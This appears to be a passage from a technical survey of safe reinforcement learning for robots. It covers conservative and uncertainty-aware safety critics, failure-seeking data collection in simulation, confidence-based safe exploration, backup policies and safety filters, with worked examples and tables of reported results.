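failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

The terms on the right have these meanings:

- χ is the failure probability that the designer allows.
- ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate of the previous policy. It shrinks as the agent completes more runs.
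- Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the extra risk of the new policy's actions. More pessimism lowers the bound.
- The last term allows for the new policy reaching states that the old one rarely visited. Here δ limits how far the policy may change in one update, and ε_C is the largest change in risk, averaged over the new policy's actions, in any single state.

With the paper's settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. The proof guarantees only that ε_C is at most 2, so the term can reach 2,800, which is no use as a limit on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. Bharadhwaj and colleagues show that enough pessimism would cancel the term, but Δ would then have to exceed 28, which is impossible because a critic with outputs between 0 and 1 can't overestimate the difference between two actions by more than 2. At these settings,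 the theorem shows which quantities matter but doesn't guarantee any level of safety.

Another theorem limits the total number of failures if the designer tightens χ over time. The limit grows with the square root of the number of training steps, so training four times as long doubles it. The proof depends on the same cancellation. The limit also grows with the number of states and actions, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles.

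The method needs a signal that marks each failure, but it doesn't need a model of the machine, a safe controller or a map of the hazards. The proof, however, assumes that every action the agent takes passes the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

#### Results

They tested the method on five simulated tasks and plotted the failures during training:

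- A point robot and a car each had to cross a maze with traps. A run failed once the agent had spent 25 steps inside traps.
- A robot arm had to push an upright block to a goal without toppling it. In another task, it had to keep the block inside a rectangle.
- A four-legged robot had to walk as fast as possible without falling. Every method started from a controller that could already stand.

The experiments compared the conservative critic with a standard algorithm that ignores safety, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for failing, a constrained method called CPO, and a safety critic that measures its uncertainty with 20 networks. The conservative critic had up to 50% fewer failures per run than earlier methods, with similar or better reward. CPO and the 20-network critic also came close to zero failures eventually, but took longer. Lowering χ reduced failures in every task but slowed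 the growth of reward. Even with χ set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times early on.

These results support the method as a whole more than its pessimism. The comparison lacks a version with α set to zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found almost the same performance, which is surprising if the amount of pessimism is what prevents failures. In a separate test with the car, they gave every method 1,000 labelled steps before training began. All the methods failed less often, and the conservative critic improved the most.

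### When pessimism hides the differences between actions

An actor learns from how the critic's estimate changes as the action changes. Suppose four speeds have true failure probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Adding 0.6 to each would preserve the differences between them, but capping the results at 1 gives 0.6, 0.7, 1 and 1. An actor at the highest speed then gets no signal that slowing down a little would help.

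*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) argues that conservative critics overestimate cost across large regions, which makes dangerous actions hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones. In regions that are already safe, the inflated cost also works against the reward and stops the policy from improving. The paper's Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates pessimism where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. It predicts total cost rather than the probability of failure, so its estimate can reflect how severe a violation is.

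The method measures uncertainty by how strongly a recorded step would affect the network's parameters, compared with the other steps in the same training batch. For a critic that stores a separate number for each action, the uncertainty is roughly 1/n, where n is how often the action appears in the batch. An action that appears once has an uncertainty near 1, and one that appears nine times has 0.11. The method weights the pessimistic term by the natural logarithm of one plus the uncertainty, and doubles that weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. The action that appears once gets a weight of 0.69, or 1.39 if doubled, and the one that appears nine times gets 0.11 if its weight is not doubled.

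Bethell and colleagues say the pessimistic term raises the estimated cost of random alternative actions, but the formula as printed would lower it, presumably because of a sign error.

After each update, the algorithm also tries to reduce the uncertainty itself. It takes the most uncertain steps in the batch, finds similar steps that the critic predicts confidently, and averages their recorded costs, giving closer steps more weight. It then trains the critic towards this average and limits how far the estimate can move. This works if danger varies smoothly. If a narrow hazard lies between two safe positions, averaging their costs would make the hazard look safe. The average also includes only immediate costs, so near an irrecoverable state it can be zero even though a collision is certain.

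Bethell and colleagues compared the method with several methods, including a standard algorithm that ignores cost (DDPG), a plain safety critic and the conservative critic. Each cell below gives the average cost per run during training, then the reward. The number after each task is its cost budget.

| Task | DDPG | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
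| Car to goal, 9 hazards (1) | 1.05 / 6.57 | 1.02 / 6.60 | 1.03 / 6.56 | 0.96 / 6.55 |
| Car to goal, 20 hazards (5) | 5.36 / 8.74 | 5.65 / 7.54 | 5.28 / 8.65 | 5.05 / 8.84 |
| Car to button, 8 hazards (5) | 9.50 / 6.20 | 5.96 / 5.12 | 5.57 / 5.48 | 6.02 / 6.38 |
| Car to button, 14 hazards (5) | 10.30 / 7.51 | 4.04 / 2.48 | 6.49 / 6.45 | 6.32 / 7.69 |
| Robot arm reaching (5) | 8.19 / −4.36 | 3.18 / 1.98 | 3.91 / −1.53 | 3.20 / 3.92 |
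| Running with speed limit (0.1) | 21.82 / 5.71 | 0.32 / 3.19 | 2.71 / 4.13 | 0.20 / 3.76 |

*Safe But Not Sorry* reports a headline reduction in violations of about 40%. The conference version (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) specifies that this is relative to DDPG, which has no safety mechanism, on the first button task, where the exact reduction is 37%. On that task, the plain and conservative critics both had lower costs than the new critic. The new critic had lower costs than the conservative critic on the other five tasks, but on the four car tasks the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The new critic also exceeded the budget on four of the six tasks.

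The other headline figure, an 83% lower gradient error than the plain critic's, comes from the goal task with 20 hazards. Bethell and colleagues compared how the predicted cost changes across the map with how the true cost changes. The mean squared error was 0.58 for the plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for the new one, a 95% reduction from the conservative critic. Adding blanket pessimism more than tripled the error, which is direct evidence for the objection, although it comes from a single task.

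Tests show that the flattening hurts the trained agents' performance. In ten runs per task, agents trained with the new method always reached the right button, while those trained with the conservative critic succeeded in 70% of runs with 8 hazards and 80% with 14. Agents trained with the plain critic had no violations, but they succeeded in only half the runs with 8 hazards and none with 14. With 8 hazards, the new method was more reliable than the conservative critic but had a higher average cost, 15.9 against 7.9.

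### The safety paradox

As an agent learns to avoid failures, its newest data contains fewer of them, so the critic has fewer examples to learn from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent that earns more reward also collects more examples of how to earn it. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety paradox as a cycle in which a safer policy leads to a worse critic, which then makes the policy less safe.

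The paper analyses a critic that estimates the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first failure, by averaging over K recorded runs from the same state. The paper's first theorem gives an upper bound on the expected error as a share of the true value. This bound rises with both the average of N and its spread. The theorem assumes that both are finite, which is possible only if the policy is certain to fail eventually, so it does not cover a policy that fails in 1% of runs and stays safe forever in the rest.

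The second theorem states that a safer policy has at least as large a spread in N. It defines "safer" as less likely, in each state, to move closer to failure at the next step. It also needs several conditions:

- A continuous function measures the distance to failure, and one step can change that distance only by a limited amount.
- The state is far from failure, and the time the agent takes to cover the first part of the distance has little to do with the time it takes for the rest.
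- Under both policies, the agent is at least as likely to move closer to failure as not.

For example, suppose a robot on a random walk starts ten steps from a ledge and moves one step towards or away from it each second. If it moves towards the ledge with probability 0.9, it falls after 12.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7 seconds. If that probability is 0.6, it falls after 50 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 35 seconds.

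Together, the theorems show that the limit on the error rises as the policy becomes safer, but they don't prove that the error itself rises. The comparison of the two below assumes a robot with a constant risk of failing at each step and γ = 0.97, the cost discount in the paper's experiments. "Typical error" means the standard deviation of the estimate.

| | Risk of 0.05 per step | Risk of 0.005 per step |
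|---|---|---|
| True average of γ^N | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Typical error with 100 runs | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| The same error as a share of the true value | 4% | 17% |
| The theorem's limit on that share | 71% | 1.6 million % |
| Typical error with 10,000 steps of data | 0.011 | 0.033 |

The relative error grows about fourfold when the number of runs is fixed, as in the theorem, but the absolute error hardly changes. The absolute error is what matters for an agent that compares the critic's output with a fixed threshold. The paradox is more convincing when the number of steps is fixed, because the safer robot's runs last ten times longer. Its 10,000 steps contain only 50 failures instead of 500, and the absolute error triples. Neither theorem establishes whether the critic becomes too optimistic or too pessimistic.

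### Collecting failures on purpose

Training on rare examples more often is a standard remedy for their rarity, but it adds no new information about failures. Yang and colleagues instead train a second policy to cause violations. Their method, feasible dual policy iteration, adds this policy to an earlier algorithm called feasible policy iteration.

The violation-seeking policy has its own critic and is trained to maximise the predicted danger while staying similar to the original policy. Once the original critic rates more than 95% of recent states as safe, the violation-seeking policy collects half of the new data, and the total amount of data stays the same. In one of the paper's navigation examples, the original policy steers round the hazards, while the violation-seeking policy drives straight through them on its way to the same goal.

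Mixing the two sets of data would make the original policy look more dangerous than it is. The method corrects this with importance sampling, which weights each recorded step by how likely the original policy was to take that action, relative to the policy that collected the data. If the original policy swerves towards a hazard with probability 0.1 and the violation-seeking policy with probability 0.4, a swerve by the violation-seeking policy gets a weight of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. For later states in the run, the weights of all earlier actions are multiplied together, so after three such swerves the weight is 0.25³, or about 0.016.

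An exact weight for a state would include every route by which each policy could reach it, but the method uses only the recorded route. To keep the product of the action weights from shrinking toward zero, it limits the KL divergence between the policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The limit in the experiments was 5, which still allows a typical weight of e^−5, or about 0.007, for a single action. If the policies differ that much, failures late in a run get almost no weight.

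#### Results on 14 tasks

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks, eight in navigation and six with a speed limit. Averaged over all of them, it had the lowest cost of nine methods, and its return was almost equal to the highest, which came from the same algorithm without the violation-seeking policy. Cost here is the number of steps in violation per run. The paper gives exact figures for six tasks:

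| Task | Cost with the second policy | Cost without it | Return with it | Return without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot to goal | 0.09 | 0.61 | 25.8 | 26.5 |
| Point robot pushing a box | 0.44 | 0.78 | 22.7 | 19.1 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,832 | 2,809 |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.00 | 0.01 | 2,620 | 2,787 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.01 | 0.09 | 5,270 | 5,351 |
| SafetyHopper | 0.33 | 2.23 | 3,119 | 2,948 |

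An average of 0.09 means that at most 9% of runs contained a violation. The benefit is clearest on the goal and hopping tasks. On the running and walking tasks, the original algorithm already had almost no violations. A simpler method with a fixed penalty did slightly better on the pushing task, with a cost of 0.38.

The experiments also support the proposed cause. Without the second policy, fewer than 1% of the stored steps were violations on nearly every task, and cost kept spiking late in training. With the second policy, the share of violations was about ten times higher on most tasks. On the four tasks where Yang and colleagues measured the critic's error, the errors clustered tightly around zero with the second policy and were more spread out without it.

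More failures did not always help. In tests on eight tasks, the average cost relative to PPO was 0.003 at the usual settings. It rose to 0.020 when the second policy took over at 50% safe states instead of 95%, and to 0.060 when the limit on the difference between the policies was raised from 5 to 10. Yang and colleagues attribute both increases to data that differs too much from the original policy's behaviour.

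Extra failures do not remove the discount bias either. With γ = 0.97 and the paper's tolerance of 0.1, a state counts as safe even when failure is certain, provided it is 76 or more steps away.

The method is meant for simulators, where crashes do no damage. On a real robot, the second policy would cause the accidents that the critic is meant to prevent. Yang and colleagues distinguish training in a simulator before deployment from learning on the real machine, and they claim safety only for the finished policy trained in a simulator.

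### Learning without visiting unsafe states

Lim and colleagues rule out visits to unsafe states even during training. They start with a behaviour policy that is supposed to stay within a known safe region. This policy can be an existing controller with added randomness, or it can be learned by imitating safe recordings. It does not need to perform well, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to find improvements.

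Their agent learns an ordinary Q-function for reward and has no separate safety critic. Since its data contains no failures, overestimated values for untried actions are the main danger. The method therefore replaces the maximum in the training target with an average that favours familiar actions:

target = r + γ · λ · ln( Σ π_b(a) · exp(Q(s′, a)/λ) )

where π_b(a) is how often the behaviour policy takes action a in the next state, and the sum covers all actions. A small extra probability keeps π_b above zero for every action. Suppose a familiar action has a value of 1 and π_b = 0.99, while an almost untried one has a value of 3, perhaps by mistake, and π_b = 0.01. The ordinary maximum is 3. With λ = 1, the average is 1.06, so the doubtful value has little influence. With λ = 0.1, it is 2.54, and most of the error gets through. The setting of λ thus determines how much the agent trusts values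 outside familiar behaviour.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small problems. In FrozenLake, an agent must cross a 16-square grid without falling into a hole. Standard Q-learning, trained on the same safe data, overestimated values near the holes. The new method gave lower values there, learned faster and varied less between runs. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and the researchers counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. With two available actions, the new method reached the maximum score, while most of the alternatives failed or were unstable. Its agents also tilted the pole least among those that reached the maximum score.

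The method did worse when the cart could apply any amount of force and the behaviour policy was learned by imitating recordings. The imitation was imperfect, the value estimates became inaccurate, and the agent was so cautious that it scored poorly. Some alternatives did better because they relied on values for actions outside the data.

Feasible dual policy iteration needs a simulator accurate enough that failures in it resemble real ones. Safe-Support Q-Learning instead needs a policy that already stays safe, which Lim and colleagues concede may be hard to guarantee in complex environments. Their agent can earn more reward than that policy, but without any examples of failure it can't learn how close its actions come to causing one.

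## When a bound can be guaranteed

Pessimistic training tends to make a critic's estimates more cautious, but the error in any one estimate is still unknown. The critic is trained on some states and actions and then used on others, so an engineer can turn its estimates into bounds only by adding an assumption that connects the two. For example, they might assume that danger changes only gradually from one state to nearby ones, that a model of the machine is accurate to within a known error, or that an existing controller is already safe.

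### Confidence limits on safety

Suppose a rover explores ground with hidden pits, and a sensor measures the safety margin of the square it stands on. If margins vary smoothly, each measurement also tells the rover something about nearby squares. A common tool for this is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for every point along with a standard deviation, which is small near the measurements and grows with distance. The limits on the margin are then

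lower limit = μ(s) − β · σ(s) and upper limit = μ(s) + β · σ(s)

where μ is the prediction, σ is its standard deviation, and β sets the level of caution. With β = 2, four squares might look like this:

| Square | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| D | −2.0 | 0.5 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

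The pessimistic set contains the squares whose lower limit is positive, A and B, and the rover may enter only these. The optimistic set contains the squares whose upper limit is positive, which adds C. The lower limits alone rule out both C and D, but the upper limits show that C could be safe, so information about it is worth collecting. D is almost certainly unsafe, and measurements near it would be wasted. The rover therefore drives to B, next to C, and measures there. If the prediction for C becomes 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, its lower limit rises to 0.4 and the rover may enter.

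The limits must hold for all squares at once. If each limit holds with 95% probability, the chance that the limits for 100 unrelated squares all hold is 0.6%. Theorems therefore use a larger β, which depends on how rough the margin function can be.

If the ground is rougher than assumed, the limits are too narrow. A Gaussian process usually expresses smoothness as a length scale, roughly the distance over which a measurement stays informative. With a standard kernel and a length scale of 1 metre, the standard deviation one metre from a single exact measurement is 80% of its value on unexplored ground. With a length scale of 3 metres, it is 32%. If an engineer chooses 3 metres when 1 is correct, the limits at that distance are less than half as wide as they should be, and the rover may drive into a pit.

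### Being able to return

A rover can get stuck in a square even if the square has a positive margin. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore defines safety as the ability to return. The designer chooses a safety level δ, such as 0.9. An exploring policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random moment, a return policy can bring it home with probability at least δ.

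The agent doesn't know exactly how its world behaves, so it holds a belief, which gives a probability to each possible world. Moldovan and Abbeel show that planning in the average of these worlds can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose a rover's only way home is up a ramp, and its wheels either always grip the ramp or never do, with equal probability. In the averaged world, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 regardless of earlier failures, so the rover gets home within ten attempts with probability 0.999. The actual probability is 0.5, because if the first attempt fails, the rest will too.

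Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. They instead compute a lower bound on the probability of return. The agent plans in the averaged world but subtracts a penalty for each action whose outcome it doesn't know. If a move either always works or never works, and the agent believes it works with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). For the ramp this is 0.5, which lowers the estimated probability of return to 0. This is a valid lower bound, since the true probability is 0.5, but a very cautious one. Moldovan and Abbeel found that half the penalty would have been enough in such worlds, which for the ramp gives an estimate of exactly 0.5.

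They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on real Martian terrain, an area of 2 by 1 kilometres. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured how much uncertainty about the terrain's height it removed in 15,000 steps:

| Explorer | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 |
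| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover whose constraint was based on the averaged world did just as badly, even at δ = 0.98.

The safety level δ is only as reliable as the agent's belief about its environment. The rover simulation modeled uncertainty about heights but not about grip. A real rover might fail to climb a slope of loose sand that its model treats as passable, so its true chance of return could be far below δ.

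### When the agent doesn't land where it aims

Later methods combined confidence limits with the need to return, but many assumed that every move ends where the agent intends. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, allow for slips. Their function measures danger, so the signs below are reversed. On a grid, a square must pass three tests before the rover may aim for it:

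- The lower limit on its margin is positive.
- From there, the rover can get back to squares already known to be safe, whatever slips occur, without leaving the squares that pass the first test.
- Every square where the rover might land by accident passes the first two tests.

If one in ten attempts to enter B ends in C, B fails the third test even though its own margin is positive. The rover first has to learn more about C from A.

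The method learns the margins but must be given the probability of each slip in advance. In 80 simulated runs on a grid where the intended move succeeded only 35% of the time, the rover always reached its goal without a violation. An earlier method that ignores slips had violations in 65% of runs.

The results were weaker when positions were continuous. Shinde and colleagues dropped the return test there because tracking the sets required too much computation, so the rover could get stuck. Of 425 runs, 6.8% had a violation, compared with 49.8% for the earlier method. They attribute the remaining violations and failures mainly to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process, such as its length scale. A variant that lowered β whenever the rover ran out of places to explore reached the goal more often (88% of runs, compared with 70%) but had more violations (9.9%).

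They also had a simulated robot arm push past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far. The randomness represented uncertainty about how each container would move. Assuming slightly more randomness reduced violations from 3.6% to none in 55 runs, but it also reduced the share of runs in which the arm reached the other side from 82% to 76%.

Sets of states become hard to manage when a machine has many state variables. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies the same idea to whole policies. Its pessimistic set starts with policies known to be safe and grows to include similar policies that should stay within the cost budget even under the worst plausible model. The agent picks a policy from this set that is likely to visit the states where its model is most uncertain. What it learns there can add more policies to the set. But the agent ignores reward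 during this exploration phase, so it may perform its task badly until the phase ends.

### A trusted policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that combines exploration with learning the task. It starts from a trusted policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. This policy can perform poorly as long as its expected discounted cost stays within a budget d. The agent tries out a new policy and switches to the trusted one before it risks exceeding the budget.

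Before each step, the agent adds up the cost so far in the run, the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the trusted policy, and a penalty for the model's uncertainty along that predicted path. If the total is below d, it takes the action. Otherwise it follows the trusted policy for the rest of the run.

Suppose the budget is 10, without discounting. The agent has incurred a cost of 4, the prediction is 3 and the penalty is 2. The total is 9, so the agent takes the action, which costs 1 and brings the cost so far to 5. For the next proposed action, the prediction is 3.5 and the penalty is 2. The total would be 10.5, so the agent switches to the trusted policy. It can do this without exceeding the budget because the first check already included the cost of following the trusted policy afterwards.

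The proof extends this reasoning to a whole run. By assumption, the trusted policy meets the budget at the start. Each accepted action leaves enough of the budget, on average, for the agent to fall back on that policy afterwards. If the agent switches to the trusted policy, the last successful check ensures that the expected total cost stays below d. If it never switches, its accumulated cost stays below d on average at every step, because future costs can't be negative.

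The agent's estimate must also be at least as high as the true expected cost. For this, Wendl and colleagues assume a calibrated model. With probability 1 − δ (here a small chance of error), the true dynamics lie within β standard deviations of the model's prediction for every state and action at once. They also assume that the dynamics are smooth and the noise is Gaussian. The penalty at each step is the model's uncertainty multiplied by

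λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ

where n is the number of state variables, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is a constant at least as large as the highest cost of one step.

With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the factor λ is about 5,900. A model uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would then add about 590 to the estimated cost, although the true discounted cost can't exceed 100. An agent with a budget below 100 would not leave the trusted policy until its model became far more accurate.

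The practical version of SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. This measure is not guaranteed to be calibrated, so the evidence for its safety comes from experiments rather than the theorem. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on five simulated tasks where the trusted policy had been trained with the wrong dynamics. It also did so on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while choosing actions 60 times a second. Over five training runs, its reward rose to about twice that of the trusted policy.

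If the model is overconfident, the penalty is too small and the agent may switch too late. If the trusted policy exceeds the budget on the real machine, the first step of the proof fails, and switching to that policy no longer restores safety. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee limits an average, so a single run can exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states to future work.

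### Simulating the way out

Yun and colleagues guarantee that the agent never fails, but they assume much more, namely exact equations of motion without randomness. Their backup policy, described earlier, steers the machine into a small, provably safe region.

At every decision, a computer simulates the backup policy from the current state for a fixed time. If the simulated run reaches the region without a violation, this proves that the state is safe. If it doesn't, the state may still be safe, because a better backup policy might have succeeded. With a badly trained backup policy, fewer states pass the test, but those that pass are still safe, so nobody has to verify the network.

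For the cart, the backup policy could be full braking, and the region could be all states in which the cart is stopped short of the wall. The cart passes this test when it is 7 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, but it would fail the test after another second at that speed.

A robot with continuous controls has too many possible actions to simulate one by one. The method instead calculates how an action would change the margins along the simulated run, and rules out actions that would shrink a margin too fast for its size. It then replaces the task policy's choice with the nearest permitted action, which makes it a safety filter. The backup policy's action is always permitted, so the filter always has at least one action available. The theorem covers any task policy, trained or untrained, as long as the robot starts inside the guaranteed set and the controller acts fast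 enough.

Yun and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone with ten state variables. The drone had to stay below a 3-metre ceiling while following a vertical loop that rose above it. All 10,000 test runs were safe, and the average position error was 0.59 metres, compared with 1.34 metres with a hand-designed backup policy. No run was safe when they removed the filter after training. Adding the filter only after training kept every run safe but made tracking 41–45% worse.

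On a simpler lane-keeping task, they compared the guaranteed set with a numerical solution. With a longer simulation time, the guaranteed set covered 98% of the true safe set on the cross-section they checked. An ordinary agent trained with a heavy penalty also completed all 10,000 test runs without a violation, so test results alone couldn't distinguish the two agents. But the ordinary agent had no proof of safety, while the other agent's proof also covers untested starting states in the guaranteed set.

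The guarantee does not hold if the machine moves differently from its equations. If a gust or a worn brake lengthens the real stopping distance, a state that passed the simulation may already be irrecoverable. Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on hardware, and they list uncertain dynamics as future work.

### Testing a learned safe set on samples

Test runs can support a weaker, statistical guarantee. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) describes how to obtain one for the states that a trained critic rates as safe. An engineer draws N of these states at random, runs the learned safety policy from each, and counts the violations. From the count, the engineer can conclude, for example, with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the set is unsafe.

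If no run ends in a violation, the required number of runs follows from

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

where ε is the largest acceptable unsafe share and β is now the chance that a worse set passes by luck. For ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, the engineer needs 688 runs. Reducing ε to 0.01% requires about 69,000. A few violations don't rule out the 1% guarantee, but five of them raise the required number to roughly 1,600.

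A set of states that fails the test can be made smaller. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses samples to estimate a limit on the critic's error, then accepts only states whose predicted safety value exceeds that limit. This corrects for the critic's overestimates of safety without retraining it, but may also exclude safe states.

The guarantee covers the set as a whole, not any particular state. If the unsafe 1% lies in a doorway that the robot crosses every hour, the robot will meet danger far more often than 1% of the time. The guarantee also holds only if the sampled states represent those the robot will meet and the test runs behave like real ones. If the floor is more slippery than in the tests, the 1% figure no longer applies. Retraining the network changes the set, so the test must be repeated with new samples.

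Rare outcomes can also be extreme. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a region built from samples may contain a future run with the stated probability yet differ greatly from the full set of places the machine can reach. Suppose 99% of braking runs end within 6 metres and the rest end at 20 metres. A 6-metre region satisfies a 99% guarantee but doesn't show that the machine can slide 20 metres.

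### Bounding harm without knowing the right model

An agent may also be unsure which kind of model describes its world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) considers an AI system that keeps a list of theories about the world and updates the probability of each as data arrives. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Under the paper's assumptions, the highest such probability among the theories that the data still support well is, with high probability, an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The system rejects an action when this bound is too high.

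Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.001, 0.2 and 0.9 respectively. If only the first two count as well supported, the bound is 0.2. A system with a limit of 0.1 rejects the action, although the weighted average of all three is only about 0.03.

The critical note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that the bound is guaranteed only if the true theory is on the list from the start, with a probability above zero. Listing theories close to the truth is not enough. In the example, the system would still report 0.2 if the real world followed an unlisted fourth theory in which harm is certain.

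The note also argues that the guarantee is circular. Checking that the list contains the truth requires knowing that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The note adds that the paper states this assumption openly, and it considers the mathematical gaps solvable in principle.

The objection also applies in part to the robots, since their guarantees assume smooth ground or exact equations. But engineers can check some of those assumptions directly by measuring a robot's grip or braking distance. Such checks are much harder for an AI system that works across many domains. If the system acts through ordinary language, someone must also define harm precisely enough for every theory to assign it a probability, which remains an open problem.

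## Using the critic to choose or replace actions

A safety critic prevents failures only if its estimates affect which actions the agent takes. The most direct way to use the estimates is to check each action just before the agent takes it and replace it if its estimated risk is too high. A component that does this is called a safety filter, or shield.

### Masking, handover and correction

Suppose the task policy proposes an action a_task, the critic estimates the safety S(s, a) of each action, and τ is the lowest safety the designer accepts.

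Masking removes the unacceptable actions and lets the policy choose among the rest:

probability of a = π(a | s) / (total π of all actions with S ≥ τ) if S(s, a) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

When actions are continuous, the agent can't check every one, so it samples a batch of actions and checks those with the critic, as SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics do. If none of them passes, the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimated safety.

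Handover gives control to a backup policy:

a = a_task if S(s, a_task) ≥ τ, and otherwise a = π_backup(s)

Minimal correction changes the proposal as little as possible:

minimise ‖a − a_task‖² subject to S(s, a) ≥ τ

Suppose the cart is 7 metres from the wall, moving at 4 metres per second, and the task policy proposes to hold that speed. With only the three original actions, masking leaves slowing down as the single option. Handover also brakes fully, to 3 metres per second. If the cart could choose any speed change up to one metre per second, minimal correction would slow it to just under 3.25, because at 3.25 it would travel exactly 7 metres before stopping (3.25 + 2.25 + 1.25 + 0.25). This interferes less with the task but leaves almost no spare distance, so the cart must then brake fully until it stops.

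Recovery RL made handover popular in 2020. It uses separate policies for the task and for recovery, so neither has to learn both the task and how to stay safe. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested it in six simulated settings, including two object-handling tasks and one image-based navigation task, and on a physical robot that avoided obstacles using images. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the best of five earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times as high on the physical robot.

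A later comparison was less favourable. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* ran Recovery RL and two correction methods on six tasks, using the same software and threshold for all three. The older correction method, Safety Layer, approximates the immediate cost as a linear function of the action and picks the action closest to the proposed one that keeps this cost within the limit. The paper's own method, Unrolling Safety Layer, uses a critic that estimates long-term cost and adjusts the action in up to 20 small gradient steps to reduce that estimate. The table gives the percentage of test steps with a violation.

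| Task | No safety method | Recovery RL | Safety Layer | Unrolling Safety Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 95.3 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12.9 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone following a circle | 48.4 | 6.2 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Point robot among hazards | 5.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

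The researchers blame Recovery RL's violations mainly on errors in its risk critic, and warn that its two policies can work against each other, leaving the agent stuck near the edge of the safe region. Safety Layer's linear approximation was inaccurate, and a correction based on the next step's cost comes too late when the danger is further ahead.

Unrolling Safety Layer has an advantage not shown in the table, since it also trains the task policy with a penalty for exceeding the limit. Without that penalty, the four-legged robot was in violation for 39% of steps, because the policy's proposed actions were too far from any safe action for 20 small correction steps to reach one. The full method's low violation rate among hazards came with a lower return, 6.4 against 12.2 for Recovery RL. The repeated correction steps also made each decision take about five times as long as with no safety method,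 although 400 decisions a second is still fast enough for most robots.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

All three rules above use an absolute threshold, which is the same in every state. In C, on the ledge, the careful step has an achievable safety of 0.8 and the hurried step 0.5, so a threshold of 0.95 rejects both. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 allows the careful step and still rejects the hurried one, but it also lets the robot move from A onto the ledge (0.72), even though a perfectly safe path is available from A.

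Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the best one available in the same state instead. Their shield works with failure probabilities, so lower is safer, and it allows an action only if

δ · F\*(s, a) ≤ min over a′ of F\*(s, a′)

where δ is between 0 and 1. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

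In C the lowest failure probability is 0.2. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows failure probabilities up to 0.4, so it permits the careful step and blocks the hurried one, which has a failure probability of 0.5. The hurried step passes only if δ is 0.4 or less. In A the lowest failure probability is 0, so the shield blocks the ledge for any δ above 0.

One could also set the threshold as a fraction of the best achievable safety, but this gives different results. If the rule required 70% of the best safety, the limit in C would be 0.56, which again blocks the hurried step, but the limit in A would be 0.7, which allows the ledge. The two rules differ most when failures are rare. An action that fails once in 100 tries is ten times as dangerous as one that fails once in 1,000, but its safety is 99% of the other's. Jansen and colleagues' version is sensitive to that difference, but it blocks every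 action with any risk wherever a perfectly safe action exists.

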